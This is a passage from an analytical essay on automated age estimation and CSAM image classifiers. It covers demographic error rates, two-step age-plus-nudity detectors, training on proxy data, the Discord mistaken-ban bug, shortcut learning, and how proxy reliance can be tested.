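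The figures by group from Gaul and colleagues are hard to interpret because the groups contain different mixes of ages. The detector's precision for under-18s was 61 percent on white faces, 26 percent on Asian faces and 24 percent on Black faces. The Asian faces mostly belonged to adults of 18 to 30 and the Black faces to men of 18 to 60, so many of the flags on them were bound to be wrong. Precision was 92 percent on faces turned far to the side, though turning the head surely doesn't make age easier to see. Most of those faces come from a collection of children's portraits, so a flag on one of them is nearly always right.

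Recall doesn't depend on the mix in this way. It was 94 percent for Asian and Black faces and nearly 100 percent for white faces, so the detector missed a larger share of minors in the first two groups. It remains unclear how much more often it wrongly flagged Asian and Black adults.

The differences between groups seem to be shrinking. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and demographic gaps were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. Three months earlier, an algorithm from the company ROC had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for women born in South Asia, the lowest so far for that group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. By the arithmetic above, an error of that size still causes many mistakes at age 20.

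### People and software on the same 47 pictures

An older experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *Human Versus Computer* (2019), Polastro, of the Brazilian Federal Police, compared three age-estimation services with people who had judged the same 47 pictures in an earlier survey. The pictures showed clothed people aged 0 to 25, and Polastro sorted the answers into under 14, 14 to 18, and over 18. People wrongly put adults in a younger group in 33 percent of cases, while the three services never did.

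The result is weaker than it sounds. Polastro's summary does not give the number of adults, but there were about 14 if the ages were spread evenly. A service that misjudged one in ten such adults would still get all 14 right 23 percent of the time. Polastro also left out pictures in which a service found no face, so the services skipped some of the pictures that people had to judge.

People were more accurate overall. The services made no mistakes with adults, so their errors must have been with minors, and they did worst with those aged 14 to 18, as one would expect from software that tends to estimate too high. The contrast between people and the services resembles the difference in caution between the German and Italian doctors.

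Polastro concluded that the software was already usable where missing some minors is acceptable, but Gaul and colleagues needed to miss very few. If Polastro had raised the services' cut-offs until they missed only one minor in a hundred, the services would almost certainly have misjudged many of the adults as minors.

The people and the services may also have used different evidence. Survey participants were asked to judge by face and body proportions, while the services needed a face to produce an estimate. Some of the participants' mistakes could therefore have come from bodies that looked young, but the experiment could not separate these from mistakes based on faces.

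### Glasses, make-up and height

Many age estimators receive only a face. Gaul and colleagues, for example, crop the picture to a small square around the face. The square doesn't show a person's height, so a petite adult should get the same estimate as a tall one with the same face. It can still include hair, glasses and perhaps a collar.

Glasses are the best-tested of these. Hanaoka and colleagues compared pictures of the same travellers with and without glasses, which is close to a large matched-pair test. Four of the six algorithms made larger errors when people wore them. The team also filmed one of its researchers for a minute, and the age estimates changed when he took off his thick-rimmed glasses, smiled, talked or frowned. An accessory can change an age estimate, much as a bra changed the raciness score of a man's photograph.

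The Kalina portraits suggest that other details matter too. Hanaoka and colleagues list clothing, hair, room light and camera noise as what varied from day to day, and note that none of these should affect an age estimate. They did not test these factors separately or measure the effect of make-up, which could be one reason for the larger errors with women.

Covering part of the face can also show which features a model uses to estimate age. In *Improving Age Estimation in Minors and Young Adults with Occluded Faces*, Chaves, Fidalgo and colleagues drew a black bar over people's eyes. The average error of a model trained on uncovered faces rose from 3.58 years without the bar to 6.46 years with it. A model trained on both kinds of picture had an average error of 4.19 years with the bar.

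They suggest that the nose or mouth may matter more than the eyes for people under 26. The second model shows that the rest of the face contains nearly enough information to estimate age. But the first model got much worse when the eyes were covered, so unless the unfamiliar black bar confused it, it may well have relied on them, even though it could have learned to do nearly as well without them.

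Some newer systems look at more than the face. In May 2026 Meta announced that its software would search users' photos and videos for signs that they were under 13, including "height or bone structure" (Help Net Security, *Meta’s AI will scan height and bone structure to detect under-13 users*, 2026). Meta therefore deliberately chose small stature as a proxy for youth. This is sensible for most people, since few adults are as small as a ten-year-old, but it is always wrong for some adults.

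Meta combines these visual signs with text and behaviour, including posts about birthdays or school, the accounts a person follows or befriends, and when they log in (Fortune, 2026). These clues could help Meta correctly classify a short adult who posts about a mortgage, but could make it more likely to misjudge one who teaches at a primary school. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reports that the company published no accuracy figures with the announcement, so nobody outside Meta can tell how often either happens.

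The closest example is still the woman with dwarfism whom TikTok banned. She told the Daily Dot that the software probably "just saw my stature", and that TikTok had banned other people with dwarfism. But she had posted without trouble for nearly two years, which is odd if her height alone caused the ban.

*The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a 2026 commentary, argues that software may also underestimate the ages of people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, which affect the shape of the face. That is plausible, but the commentary presents no tests, and it notes that nobody has measured accuracy for disabled people as NIST has for sex and region of birth. It also points out that an adult with an intellectual disability may be unable to upload an identity document alone, and so may be unable to use the check meant to correct the software's mistake.

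No public test seems to have isolated the effect of a petite build by comparing small and tall adults while keeping their faces and ages the same. The cases involving dwarfism can't replace such a test, because a photograph shows only a person's proportions, not their height, unless it includes something of known size, such as a door. Children have large heads for their bodies, and so do many adults with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism. A petite woman usually has ordinary adult proportions, so software that misjudges people with achondroplasia might judge her correctly.

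Meta or TikTok could test whether the software responds to height by scoring the same photographs whole and cropped to the face, for short and tall adults of the same age. Only some of the photographs would include a door or another adult for scale. If short adults get lower estimates from the whole photograph only when it includes something for scale, the software is responding to height. If they get lower estimates with or without it, something else about the body or the clothes is responsible.

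## Detectors built from an age estimate and a nudity score

An age estimator can't distinguish a photo of a child at a birthday party from an abuse image of a child, and a nudity detector doesn't measure age. Some developers therefore combine the two and flag a picture when one model detects a minor and the other detects sexual content. Such a detector relies on proxies by design, so anyone who knows the design can predict many of its mistakes.

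### Why researchers train on substitutes

US federal law prohibits producing, distributing, receiving and possessing CSAM (US Department of Justice, *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2023), and most other countries have similar bans. A university team therefore can't collect thousands of examples, as it would for a tumour detector. At best, a police force or a hotline runs the team's software on its own computers and sends back the totals.

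Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* that people can often recover training data from a model, so a model trained on abuse images is itself sensitive. They recommend training instead on *proxy tasks*, which are related tasks with lawful data, such as estimating age, recognising nudity or identifying a type of room. The police then test the model on real material.

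Coelho and colleagues' protocol starts by asking investigators what matters in the images, and the answers don't always support the usual detection tasks. In interviews they cite, investigators said that nudity does not automatically make a picture indecent, and that the posing and other images of the same victim found with it can be better clues.

Even the police may face limits on training models with abuse images. Coelho and colleagues cite a 2021 document in which the UK government forbids training models on its national Child Abuse Image Database, whoever handles the data. Yet Police Professional's *AI to reduce the burden on child abuse Investigators* reports that developers had trained grading software for British police on a large part of that database. The UK government's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* announced the software while Sajid Javid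 was Home Secretary, which was before 2021, so the rule may have changed in between.

Substitute data can include illegal images. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that it contained nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful pictures of minors. The centre looked only for material it already knew, so there may have been more.

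404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts, and he could not get back into them for months, although he had reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation. Google's software was apparently right about the images, so the fault lay in how the company treated Russo.

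### Two steps and four harmless pictures

The rule "flag if a minor is present and the image is sexually explicit" requires two checks. Software finds the people in a picture, estimates their ages and checks whether the youngest is below a cut-off. A separate model scores the picture for sexual content, and the system checks whether the score exceeds a threshold. The system flags the picture only if both conditions are met.

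*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes this design for a Polish hotline. Other systems, such as the European police tool 4NSEEK, use a less rigid version. 4NSEEK combines an age estimate, a pornography score, a search for sexual organs and an analysis of the file name into one score from 0 to 9, according to *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020).

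The table shows how the strict version processes four harmless pictures. In the last column, "perfect" means that each step is correct about everything the picture shows.

| Picture | Minor present? | Step that fails | Flagged if both steps are perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler in the bath | Yes | Explicitness, if the model scores bare skin | No |
| Close-up of a child's genitals for a doctor | Yes | Explicitness | Possibly, because the purpose is not in the picture |
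| Young-looking adult in lawful pornography | No | Age | Possibly, because the date of birth is not in the picture |
| Clothed child beside an adult in swimwear | Yes | Explicitness, if the model treats swimwear as sexual | No |

Better models can fix the bath and swimwear pictures, because a careful person can see that neither is sexual. The medical close-up and the young-looking adult depend on facts that the camera didn't record. (If the close-up shows no face, the outcome also depends on what the developer does with a missing age.)

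The system can flag the swimwear picture even when both steps are correct. If the developer uses a "racy" score whose definition includes skimpy clothing, the system will flag a family at the beach because the picture contains both a child and skimpy clothing. The rule does not check whether the two facts concern the same person, so it would also flag a lawful nude photograph of an adult if a child's framed school portrait hung on the wall behind.

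Matching each person's estimated age to that person's own nudity score would prevent both mistakes. But it would also miss pictures of sexual activity in front of a child, which can itself be abuse and has a separate label at the Polish hotline.

Requiring both steps to flag a picture protects some pictures much better than others. Suppose a service holds 200,000 family pictures of children, 50,000 pictures of lawful adult pornography and 750,000 other pictures of adults. The age step wrongly classifies 10 percent of adults as minors. The explicitness step flags all the pornography, but also 2 percent of all the other pictures.

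If the errors are independent, the system flags 4,000 of the family pictures, 5,000 of the pornographic ones and 1,500 of the rest. It flags an ordinary picture of an adult only if the age estimate and the nudity score are both wrong, whereas one error is enough for a picture of a child. Ordinary pictures of adults therefore make up three quarters of the collection but only a seventh of the false positives.

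### How well software recognises explicit pictures

Al-Nabki and colleagues tested a pornography classifier released by Yahoo on 6,000 pictures from a research collection, half adult pornography and half harmless images. Despite its title, the study did not test the classifier on abuse images. The classifier labeled 74 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers were mainly interested in speed on different computers.

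The published precision (0.78) and recall (0.74) seem to be averages over the harmless and the pornographic pictures, because the F1 score, which combines them, is lower (0.73) than it would be if both values described only one kind of picture. If so, the classifier must have been right about roughly 93 percent of one kind and 55 percent of the other, but the paper doesn't show which. The classifier either flagged nearly half of the harmless pictures, some of which the researchers describe as showing a lot of skin, or missed nearly half of the pornography.

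Gutfeter and colleagues used much more relevant pictures. Experts at the hotline, Dyżurnet, which receives reports from internet users, had labelled 7,688 images in detail. The researchers could not look at the illegal ones, so they sent their programs to an isolated server and received only the results.

The researchers divided the images into three classes. *Sexual activity* had 2,203 images, and *sexual posing* had 2,715, most of which showed one naked person posing sexually for the camera. The other 2,770 were neutral, but 1,206 of those contained nudity or mild erotica, because people rarely report ordinary photos, such as holiday snapshots, to a hotline. The researchers found sexual posing hard to distinguish from neutral nudity. They defined sexual posing as requiring both visible private parts and a suggestive pose, so a photo of a toddler in the bath should count as neutral.

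The simplest model was *end-to-end*, meaning that one network classified the whole picture. Its best version separated explicit from neutral pictures with 90.2 percent accuracy. A *region-based* model found each person, classified them separately, and gave the picture the most serious result. Its accuracy was 89.3 percent, or 89.8 percent with hand-drawn outlines of people.

These differences are small, but the region-based version is more useful to reviewers because it can show which person caused the flag. In the example of the child beside an adult in swimwear, a reviewer would see at once that the software had reacted to the adult.

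Another region-based model looked for genitals and the anal area. Detecting these body parts can't replace a judgement about sexual content. The experts labelled about 257 of the 2,770 neutral pictures (about 9 percent) as showing these parts, including pictures of bathing children and nudist beaches. Even a perfect detector of these body parts would have wrongly flagged those pictures. The actual detector also mistook armpits, lips and fingers for genitals.

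Gutfeter and colleagues also trained a model only on adult pornography and everyday photographs, as a team without access to illegal material would have to. It classified 71 percent of the hotline's pictures correctly, compared with 89.6 percent for a model trained on the hotline's own data. Because 64 percent of the test pictures were explicit, a program that labelled every picture explicit would have scored 64 percent, so the model had learned very little about this material from the substitute data.

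### Finding children in ordinary pictures

The age step also has difficulties with images unlike the tidy portraits developers usually test it on. Halvani's *High-Accurate Age Estimation for Minors* describes a model meant to work alongside a nudity detector and notes that most collections of minors' pictures contain only front-facing images.

*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes a more varied test, built from 10,000 captioned web pictures in which software had found people. Two of the researchers decided whether each picture showed somebody under 18, counting statues, drawings and cartoon characters. They found a child in 1,675 pictures and none in 8,262, and could not agree on the other 63.

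They then compared two kinds of detector. One gave only the caption to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The other used Amazon's Rekognition, which returns an age range for each face. If the range is 16 to 24, a rule that uses the lowest age counts the person as a child, while one that uses the midpoint counts the person as an adult. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

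| Detector | Pictures with a child flagged | Pictures without a child flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Caption only | 45.9% | 3.3% | 74% |
| Face, lowest age | 64.1% | 5.1% | 72% |
| Face, midpoint | 61.0% | 2.5% | 83% |
| Caption or face (lowest age) | 75.3% | 8.2% | 65% |

Using the midpoint halved the false positives while finding only slightly fewer children. Accepting a flag from either detector found the most children, but about a third of the resulting flags were wrong. Raising the age cut-off to find 74.9 percent of the children by face would have made the software flag five and a half times as many pictures without a child.

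The caption model wrongly flagged a caption about a "baby bump" and another about a loft with "twins", which apparently meant beds. These mistakes are easy to understand because both words usually accompany children, but neither picture showed a child.

This test can't measure how often software mistakes real adults for minors, because the researchers labelled people by *apparent* age and deliberately did not look anyone up. If they took a woman of 22 for 16, a detector that did the same was marked correct. The dataset does suit a law or rule about apparent age.

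Counting statues and cartoons as children has a similar effect. The choice is reasonable because some laws cover fictional children. But an age step that learned this rule would classify a marble cherub on a fountain as a child, and a nudity step would classify it as nude. Both steps could then flag holiday photographs of Rome that contain no real child.

### A high score without knowing anyone's age

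*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of substitutes on images held by Brazil's Federal Police. Seven models, none of them made to recognise abuse, supplied information about nudity, age and gender, pose, objects, skin tone and type of scene. A small final model then learned from the police images how to combine this information. Only the police handled the images, and the final model is the only one that has to stay secret.

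The researchers report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of CSAM flagged and the share of other images left alone. Guessing scores 50 percent. The best combination reached 91.9 percent on the images used to choose between combinations and 87.0 percent on images kept back for the final test.

Nearly all of the detector's performance came from the nudity model. With that model alone, the detector scored 87.1 percent using the model's full output and 90.5 percent using a compressed version. With the age and gender model alone, it scored 59.4 and 52.1 percent in the same two tests, close to guessing.

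The contents of the collection explain much of this. Of its 2,138 images, 836 are labelled CSAM and only 286 are adult pornography. Suppose a detector recognises nudity perfectly, has no information about age, and all the nudity is in those two groups. It would flag all the CSAM and wrongly flag the 286 pornographic images, but it would correctly pass the other 1,016, which are 78 percent of the 1,302 images that aren't CSAM. Its balanced accuracy would be 89 percent. A detector that can't tell adults from children could therefore score about as well as the one the researchers built, even though it would be nearly useless on a computer full of lawful pornography.

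The CSAM label also favours nudity detection. The collection counts an image as CSAM if it shows a child of up to 13 together with nudity or sexual activity. A picture of a naked toddler in the bath meets this definition, so a detector that flagged it would be scored as correct. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that the collection's make-up may favour nudity detection.

An earlier system on the same collection comes closer to the plain two-step rule, because it joined Yahoo's pornography classifier to an age estimator. It found 65 percent of the CSAM, and 69 percent of its flags were right, according to the comparison by Ernesto and colleagues. (The accuracy listed beside these figures doesn't fit them if all the images were used, so they are best read as approximate.)

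The police expert who looked at a plot of how the nudity model arranged the images also noticed that the model had placed young girls in swimwear near adult pornography, and boys in swimwear further away. This was one person's observation, without a count, and being near pornography on a plot is not the same as being flagged. But it agrees with the audits in which other classifiers flagged women far more often than men, and it suggests that a beach photograph of a daughter is more likely to be flagged than one of a son.

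Adding other clues does not necessarily protect families from false flags. Coelho and colleagues tested a model trained on public pictures to recognise types of room, and gave it five examples each of CSAM and other images for comparison. It recognised 91 percent of the CSAM in the Brazilian collection, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 59 percent of the other images. They suspect that nudity unconnected with abuse caused these false flags. Rooms are also a weak clue for telling families from offenders, since both have bathrooms and bedrooms.

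### Training directly on confirmed abuse images

Google and the child-safety organisation Thorn instead train classifiers on images that experts have confirmed as abuse. Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) argues that adult pornography "differs drastically from CSAM content". Thorn sells a competing product, but the Polish result supports its claim, since a model trained only on lawful pictures did barely better than one that labelled everything explicit.

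Direct training has another advantage for harmless pictures. A two-step system only estimates age and sexual content, and treats the combination as abuse. A model trained on both abuse images and harmless pictures, such as bath photographs, can learn other visible differences between them that nobody thought to turn into a step.

A classifier trained directly on CSAM can also learn accidental associations. When Gutfeter and colleagues trained a model on the hotline's pictures alone, it wrongly flagged everyday photographs of people eating or holding something near their mouths, close-ups of hands, and scenes with a bed. Its training examples included few ordinary pictures from which it could learn that these things are usually innocent. That model judged only sexual content, but a classifier trained directly on CSAM could make the same kind of mistake.

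With a two-step system, a reviewer can at least see whether the age estimate or the explicitness score led to a flag, while a direct classifier may give only one number. Training on images of real abuse also did not stop Google's classifier from flagging the San Francisco father's photographs.

In practice the two designs mix. In the workflow Google suggests to partners who use its Content Safety API, pornography filters or other classifiers come first, then Google's own classifier, then a human reviewer. If a partner uses a pornography filter first, a bath photograph reaches Google's classifier only if the filter has wrongly flagged it as sexual. A good filter would therefore keep many family pictures from reaching Google's classifier, but those that get through would be the ones software is most likely to flag.

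Choosing between the designs on evidence is hard. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, write that an engineer comparing products typically can't find out which design a company uses, let alone how often it errs. Roke's *Vigil AI datasheet* (2025), for a British product, lists separate classes for lawful adult pornography and for "Benign/Distraction" images, which is a sensible way to keep them apart from CSAM, but the entry for accuracy reads "Please contact for details". Nobody seems to have published a comparison of both designs on the same harmless family photographs.

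### Adding harmless pictures to the training data

The obvious remedy is to train the model on more pictures that contain the proxy but not the abuse, as Google did with pictures of babies in baths and children under sprinklers. Among these studies, only Gutfeter and colleagues measured the effect of such a change.

After seeing the mistakes with food and hands, they trained the model first on additional pictures, including everyday photographs from the public collection COCO, and then on the hotline's images. The false positive rate on a separate set of COCO photographs fell from 1.6 to 0.8 percent, equivalent to a drop from 16,000 to 8,000 per million photographs.

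COCO is the most likely cause of the improvement, because all three mixtures the researchers tried included it, and each roughly halved errors on everyday photographs. But they never added COCO alone, so the other new pictures could have helped. The test photographs also came from COCO, so some of the gain may come from training and testing on the same collection.

Accuracy improved much less on the hotline's images, which were harder to classify. It rose from 89.6 to 90.2 percent, even though the best mixtures included nearly 1,900 additional neutral images with nudity or mild erotica. With only COCO and adult pornography added, it fell to 87.5 percent. The paper doesn't report a separate error rate for harmless nudity, so it doesn't show whether a family's bath photographs became less likely to be wrongly flagged.

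Ordinary pictures of children are harder to obtain properly than pictures of people eating. Coelho and colleagues note that researchers have often taken them from the web, although a UNICEF report on children's data strongly advises against this without proper consent. My Pictures Matter, a project of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, asks adults, who can consent for themselves, to donate photographs from their own childhoods. Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse* stresses that donors should be able to see how researchers use the pictures.

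The project aimed to collect at least 100,000 photographs in six months to help software recognise children in "safe" situations, according to iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse*. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse* says the purpose was to help save children from abuse and bring offenders to justice, and that the software would help investigators, who often have to look through tens of thousands of images by hand. No published test seems to show whether the donated pictures reduced false positives.

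Donated childhood photographs could also introduce a new proxy. They are often scans of old prints, with faded colours and visible grain, while most abuse images police now seize are presumably digital. A model trained on both could learn to treat faded pictures as safe and sharp ones as suspicious. It would then do well in tests on other donated photographs but still flag a picture a parent took yesterday. Researchers could check for this by testing the model on recent family photographs, with the parents' consent.

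Donors also choose what to send, and they probably send birthday photos more readily than bath photos. The most useful examples are the ones a detector is likely to get wrong, such as bath photos, but assembling a large collection of photos of naked children would be dangerous because offenders would want it. Hotlines and police forces already hold some harmless pictures of this kind on secure computers. Training a detector on those computers, as the Polish team did, avoids creating another collection.

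More training examples would help least with young-looking adults. A developer could lower their scores by training the model on lawful pornography whose performers have proved their age. But if a 20-year-old woman and a 17-year-old girl look alike, the same training would also lower the girl's score.

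## What a wrong flag can and cannot show about what a detector learned

A detector that flags a photograph of a child in the bath may have learned to detect naked children instead of abuse. The flag alone is weak evidence of this, because detectors flag harmless pictures for many reasons unrelated to learning the wrong category.

### What the inference assumes

A wrong flag shows that a detector relies on a proxy only if a classifier scored the picture. A hash match, a complaint from another user or a bug can each cause someone to lose an account without a classifier scoring the image. The picture must also fall outside the category the classifier was trained to detect, which may be wider than the legal one. It must contain enough information for a careful viewer to see that it is harmless. Finally, the score must be high because of the proxy, since a picture can also be flagged for scoring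 slightly above a very low threshold.

One wrongly flagged picture shows only one mistake. A claim about what the detector learned describes how it scores a whole class of pictures, including many that nobody has complained about.

In most public cases, at least one of these conditions is unknown. The first is unknown for the video of three dogs at a window, because Meta never publicly confirmed that the video led to the ban. Someone would need to establish that the software scored the video before asking what it detected in the dogs.

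### Other explanations for the same flag

A company that wants to miss very few of the images it is looking for sets a low threshold, and even a classifier that has learned the right category will then flag many harmless pictures. The European Commission says each company can choose to accept more false positives and have human reviewers filter them out. The forensic age estimator with a cut-off of 32 is an extreme example, since flagging a 31-year-old would not show that it had learned to classify 31-year-olds as children.

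The classifier may also have learned its labels correctly. In the Brazilian police collection, a picture is labeled CSAM if it shows a young child together with nudity, so a model trained on those labels should flag bath photographs. If YouTube trains its software on decisions made under its rule against comic nudity, the software should flag the Australian boy's video too. People chose both categories, which may be too broad. More training examples with the same labels would make the model flag such pictures more reliably.

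When an image alone doesn't show which category it belongs to, as with the San Francisco father's photographs for a doctor, any detector has to guess. A wrong guess is therefore weak evidence that training went wrong.

Human reviewers also make errors. Google's reviewers apparently looked for a rash in those photographs, which is evidence about how people judged medical pictures, not about the classifier. Mass reporting may bypass the classifier. TikTok banned the cosplayer Mia Rios while other users were attacking her, and user complaints led to most of Facebook's early removals of breastfeeding photographs.

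Few of the documented cases survive all these objections. The Brazilian breast cancer post comes close, because Facebook confirmed that software alone removed it and the title on the picture explained its purpose. But the model probably learned the ban on visible nipples quite well and failed to learn the exception for such posts. The photographs of a man with and without a bra are better evidence that a detector relies on a proxy, because the journalists chose what to change and could see the scores.

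### Discord's 8,400 mistaken bans

In July 2026 the chat service Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, gives chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft as examples. One user claimed that Discord had permanently suspended an account over a Minecraft screenshot alleged to be CSAM. Most of the angry users blamed AI, but Discord seemed to avoid using that word.

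GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* gives the fullest account of Discord's explanation. The company's systems compare uploads with known harmful material, and this "similarity matching" sometimes produces false matches. The software is supposed to pause the user's uploads while staff check the picture. A bug made it ban the account instead, and kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the user.

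If Discord's account is right, a software bug caused the bans but not the false matches. Without the bug, users would have noticed only a short interruption, and the thousands of false positives it exposed would normally have left no public trace. Discord didn't say how many correct matches the system made over the same period, so nobody outside the company can calculate its precision.

Discord also did not say how it measures similarity. If it uses hashes, two unrelated pictures may have had nearly the same hash, which seems more likely for a plain grid than for a crowded street. The European Commission describes another tool that Discord developed to find both known and new CSAM. It uses CLIP, a model trained to associate images with text. If that tool made the false matches, they resulted partly from what a model had learned. Even then, a false match would show only that the model placed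 a grid close to something on the list, not that it had learned to treat grids as CSAM.

The reports about grids also gave a misleading picture of the errors overall. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, wrote that the bug had banned about 200 users over grid-like images in one weekend, and about 8,000 more since May over other benign images. (The support team put the second figure at 8,200.) Grids therefore account for only about 2 percent of the mistaken bans. Dellinger nevertheless opens with the idea that Discord had drawn a "very strange hard line: no grids".

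Discord wrongly banned about 100 users a day over the weekend, fewer than the roughly 130 to 240 a day it had been banning before then, depending on when in May the bug began. The later bans probably attracted attention because the pictures had something obvious in common, which let users recognise each other's cases. Anyone who used the complaints to work out what the system responded to would have learned about the 200 weekend bans but nothing about the 8,200 earlier ones.

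Blaming the reviewers would also have been a mistake, because by Discord's account no person decided that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* says such a decision is hard to imagine. The article also mentions a note that users attached to Discord's statement on X, disputing that everyone had been reinstated.

According to Discord's full thread, most of the blame lay with what happened after the flag. A reader who saw only the first post, preserved by the AI Incident Database, would have blamed the detector, because that post described Discord's safety systems as having "incorrectly triggered" and mentioned only the 200 accounts.

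### An innocent user and an illegal image

Google locked the developer Mark Russo out of his account over a dataset, telling him that the account "has content that involves a child being sexually abused or exploited", as quoted by 404 Media. The flag was apparently correct, but the suspicion of Russo was mistaken. He had not known about the images, and his own report eventually led to the dataset's removal.

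Academic papers cite the dataset, and an academic file-sharing site distributed it. An observer who knew only that Google had banned a developer over a respected research collection would probably have counted the case as a false positive, and might even have cited it as evidence that Google's classifier confuses ordinary pictures with abuse. Clearing a user is good evidence of the user's innocence, but somebody still has to check the image to determine whether the flag was wrong.

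In a German case from 2026, by contrast, the reported videos were harmless, but there is no sign that any detector misjudged them. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* ("Federal police report child pornography that isn't"; Meister, 2026) describes how Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, accused a hosting company of distributing illegal material. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a 1988 documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not checked the videos, and they admitted the error only after the reporter asked about it.

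A machine may have misread a scene in the documentary, but the mistake could equally have come from a wrong entry in a list of web addresses. In that case, the film's content had nothing to do with it.

### Shortcut learning

Models sometimes learn the wrong thing, and researchers call one common form of this *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

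Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers put the shapes in the other corners, it labeled the stars as moons and the moons as stars. It had learned to tell them apart by position rather than shape.

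Adding test pictures from the original source would never have revealed this, because position and shape always went together in them. For the same reason, a high score on images held back from a detector's own training collection can't rule out that the detector relies on a proxy. If nearly every picture of a naked child in the collection is abuse material, a detector that responds to nakedness will score very well.

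The stars and moons also show that a deliberate test can establish much more than a chance mistake can. One misclassified star could have been badly drawn. Moving all the shapes to the other corners and finding that the answers follow the position is much stronger evidence that the classifier learned position rather than shape.

This kind of test requires someone to suspect the right feature first. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) is one attempt to remove that requirement. It searches a trained model's internal representation of images for shortcuts, without labels that name the suspected feature, and then retrains the model to depend less on those shortcuts. The Brazilian police expert who noticed where a nudity model had placed girls in swimwear was doing a cruder version of this search by eye.

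These methods help find features that may explain a wrong flag. But a feature found inside a model may have little effect on its final score, so researchers still need to test that effect with pictures. The methods also require access to the model and a suitable set of images, so only companies and the organizations that work with them can use these methods on CSAM classifiers.

### A physician, a pharmacist and a white coat

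A complete test of the hospital's physician detector would use pictures of a physician and a pharmacist, each with and without a white coat. Suppose everyone wears a legible badge giving their profession, so the category is visible in the picture. The table gives invented scores for a sound detector and for one that relies on the coat.

| | Sound detector, coat | Sound detector, no coat | Proxy-reliant detector, coat | Proxy-reliant detector, no coat |
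|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Pharmacist | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The two detectors give almost identical scores on ordinary photographs from the archive. Both give 0.95 for the physician, and they give 0.04 and 0.05 for the pharmacist.

The hospital tests the proxy by changing the coat and keeping the profession the same. Removing the physician's coat lowers the sound detector's score by 0.03 and the proxy-reliant detector's by 0.80. For the pharmacist, the drops are 0.02 and 0.83.

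The hospital then keeps the coat on and changes the profession instead. The sound detector's score falls by 0.89 from the physician to the pharmacist, but the other detector's falls by only 0.07. This second comparison is necessary because a detector that ignored the coat and everything else, giving every picture the same score, would pass the first one perfectly.

A single wrong flag shows only that the pharmacist in the coat scored above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.80, the flag would point to the proxy-reliant detector. But a hospital determined not to miss any physician might set the threshold at 0.05, and then the sound detector would also flag the pharmacist, with a score of 0.06. An outsider who sees the flag but not the score or the threshold can't tell which detector produced it.

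Real detectors will often fall between these two. Suppose a detector's score starts at 0.05, and the badge raises it by 0.50 and the coat by 0.40. The physician gets 0.95 with the coat and 0.55 without it, and the pharmacist gets 0.45 with the coat and 0.05 without it. This detector has learned the profession but also relies on the coat, so saying that it "learned the wrong category" would be half right at best.

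### The half that outsiders can lawfully test

For a CSAM classifier, the physician's row would consist of abuse images, which an academic or a journalist can't lawfully collect. Generating such images instead can also be a crime.

Outsiders can lawfully test a detector with harmless pictures if the people in them (or their parents) agree. They might photograph the same clothed family in a bathroom and a kitchen, or an adult in a school uniform and in plain clothes. If the bathroom or uniform pictures repeatedly scored much higher, that would be good evidence that the detector responds to the room or the uniform.

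Scores on harmless images would not show what else the detector had learned. Suppose a coat raises the pharmacist's score from 0.05 to 0.45. The physician might get 0.95 in a coat and 0.55 without one, as with the mixed detector above, which recognises physicians but gives too much weight to coats. Or the physician might get the same scores as the pharmacist, because the detector responds only to coats. The pharmacist, who is the harmless case, gets the same scores from both detectors.

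So outsiders can establish that a proxy moves the score, but not that the detector learned the proxy instead of the category. That claim requires both rows of the table. A company, hotline or police force that lawfully holds the images could fill in both rows and publish the average score for each cell without releasing any picture. The Polish hotline's arrangement with its researchers, who sent in programs and received only results, shows that such cooperation is practical.

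The legal obstacle is specific to images of minors. For adult nudity, all four cells can be filled with lawful pictures, and the main difficulty is access. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold tools that returned scores, so the journalists could see how a bra affected them. Instagram's nudity detector offers no such access. Someone testing it by posting pictures would see only which ones stayed up, and might lose the account before finishing.

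Outsiders can learn more from results on harmless images when a detector has two steps, because the developer has already disclosed that the system combines an age estimate with a nudity score. They can then test each step separately on images of adults, to the extent that the developer makes the steps available.

### When most flags are wrong

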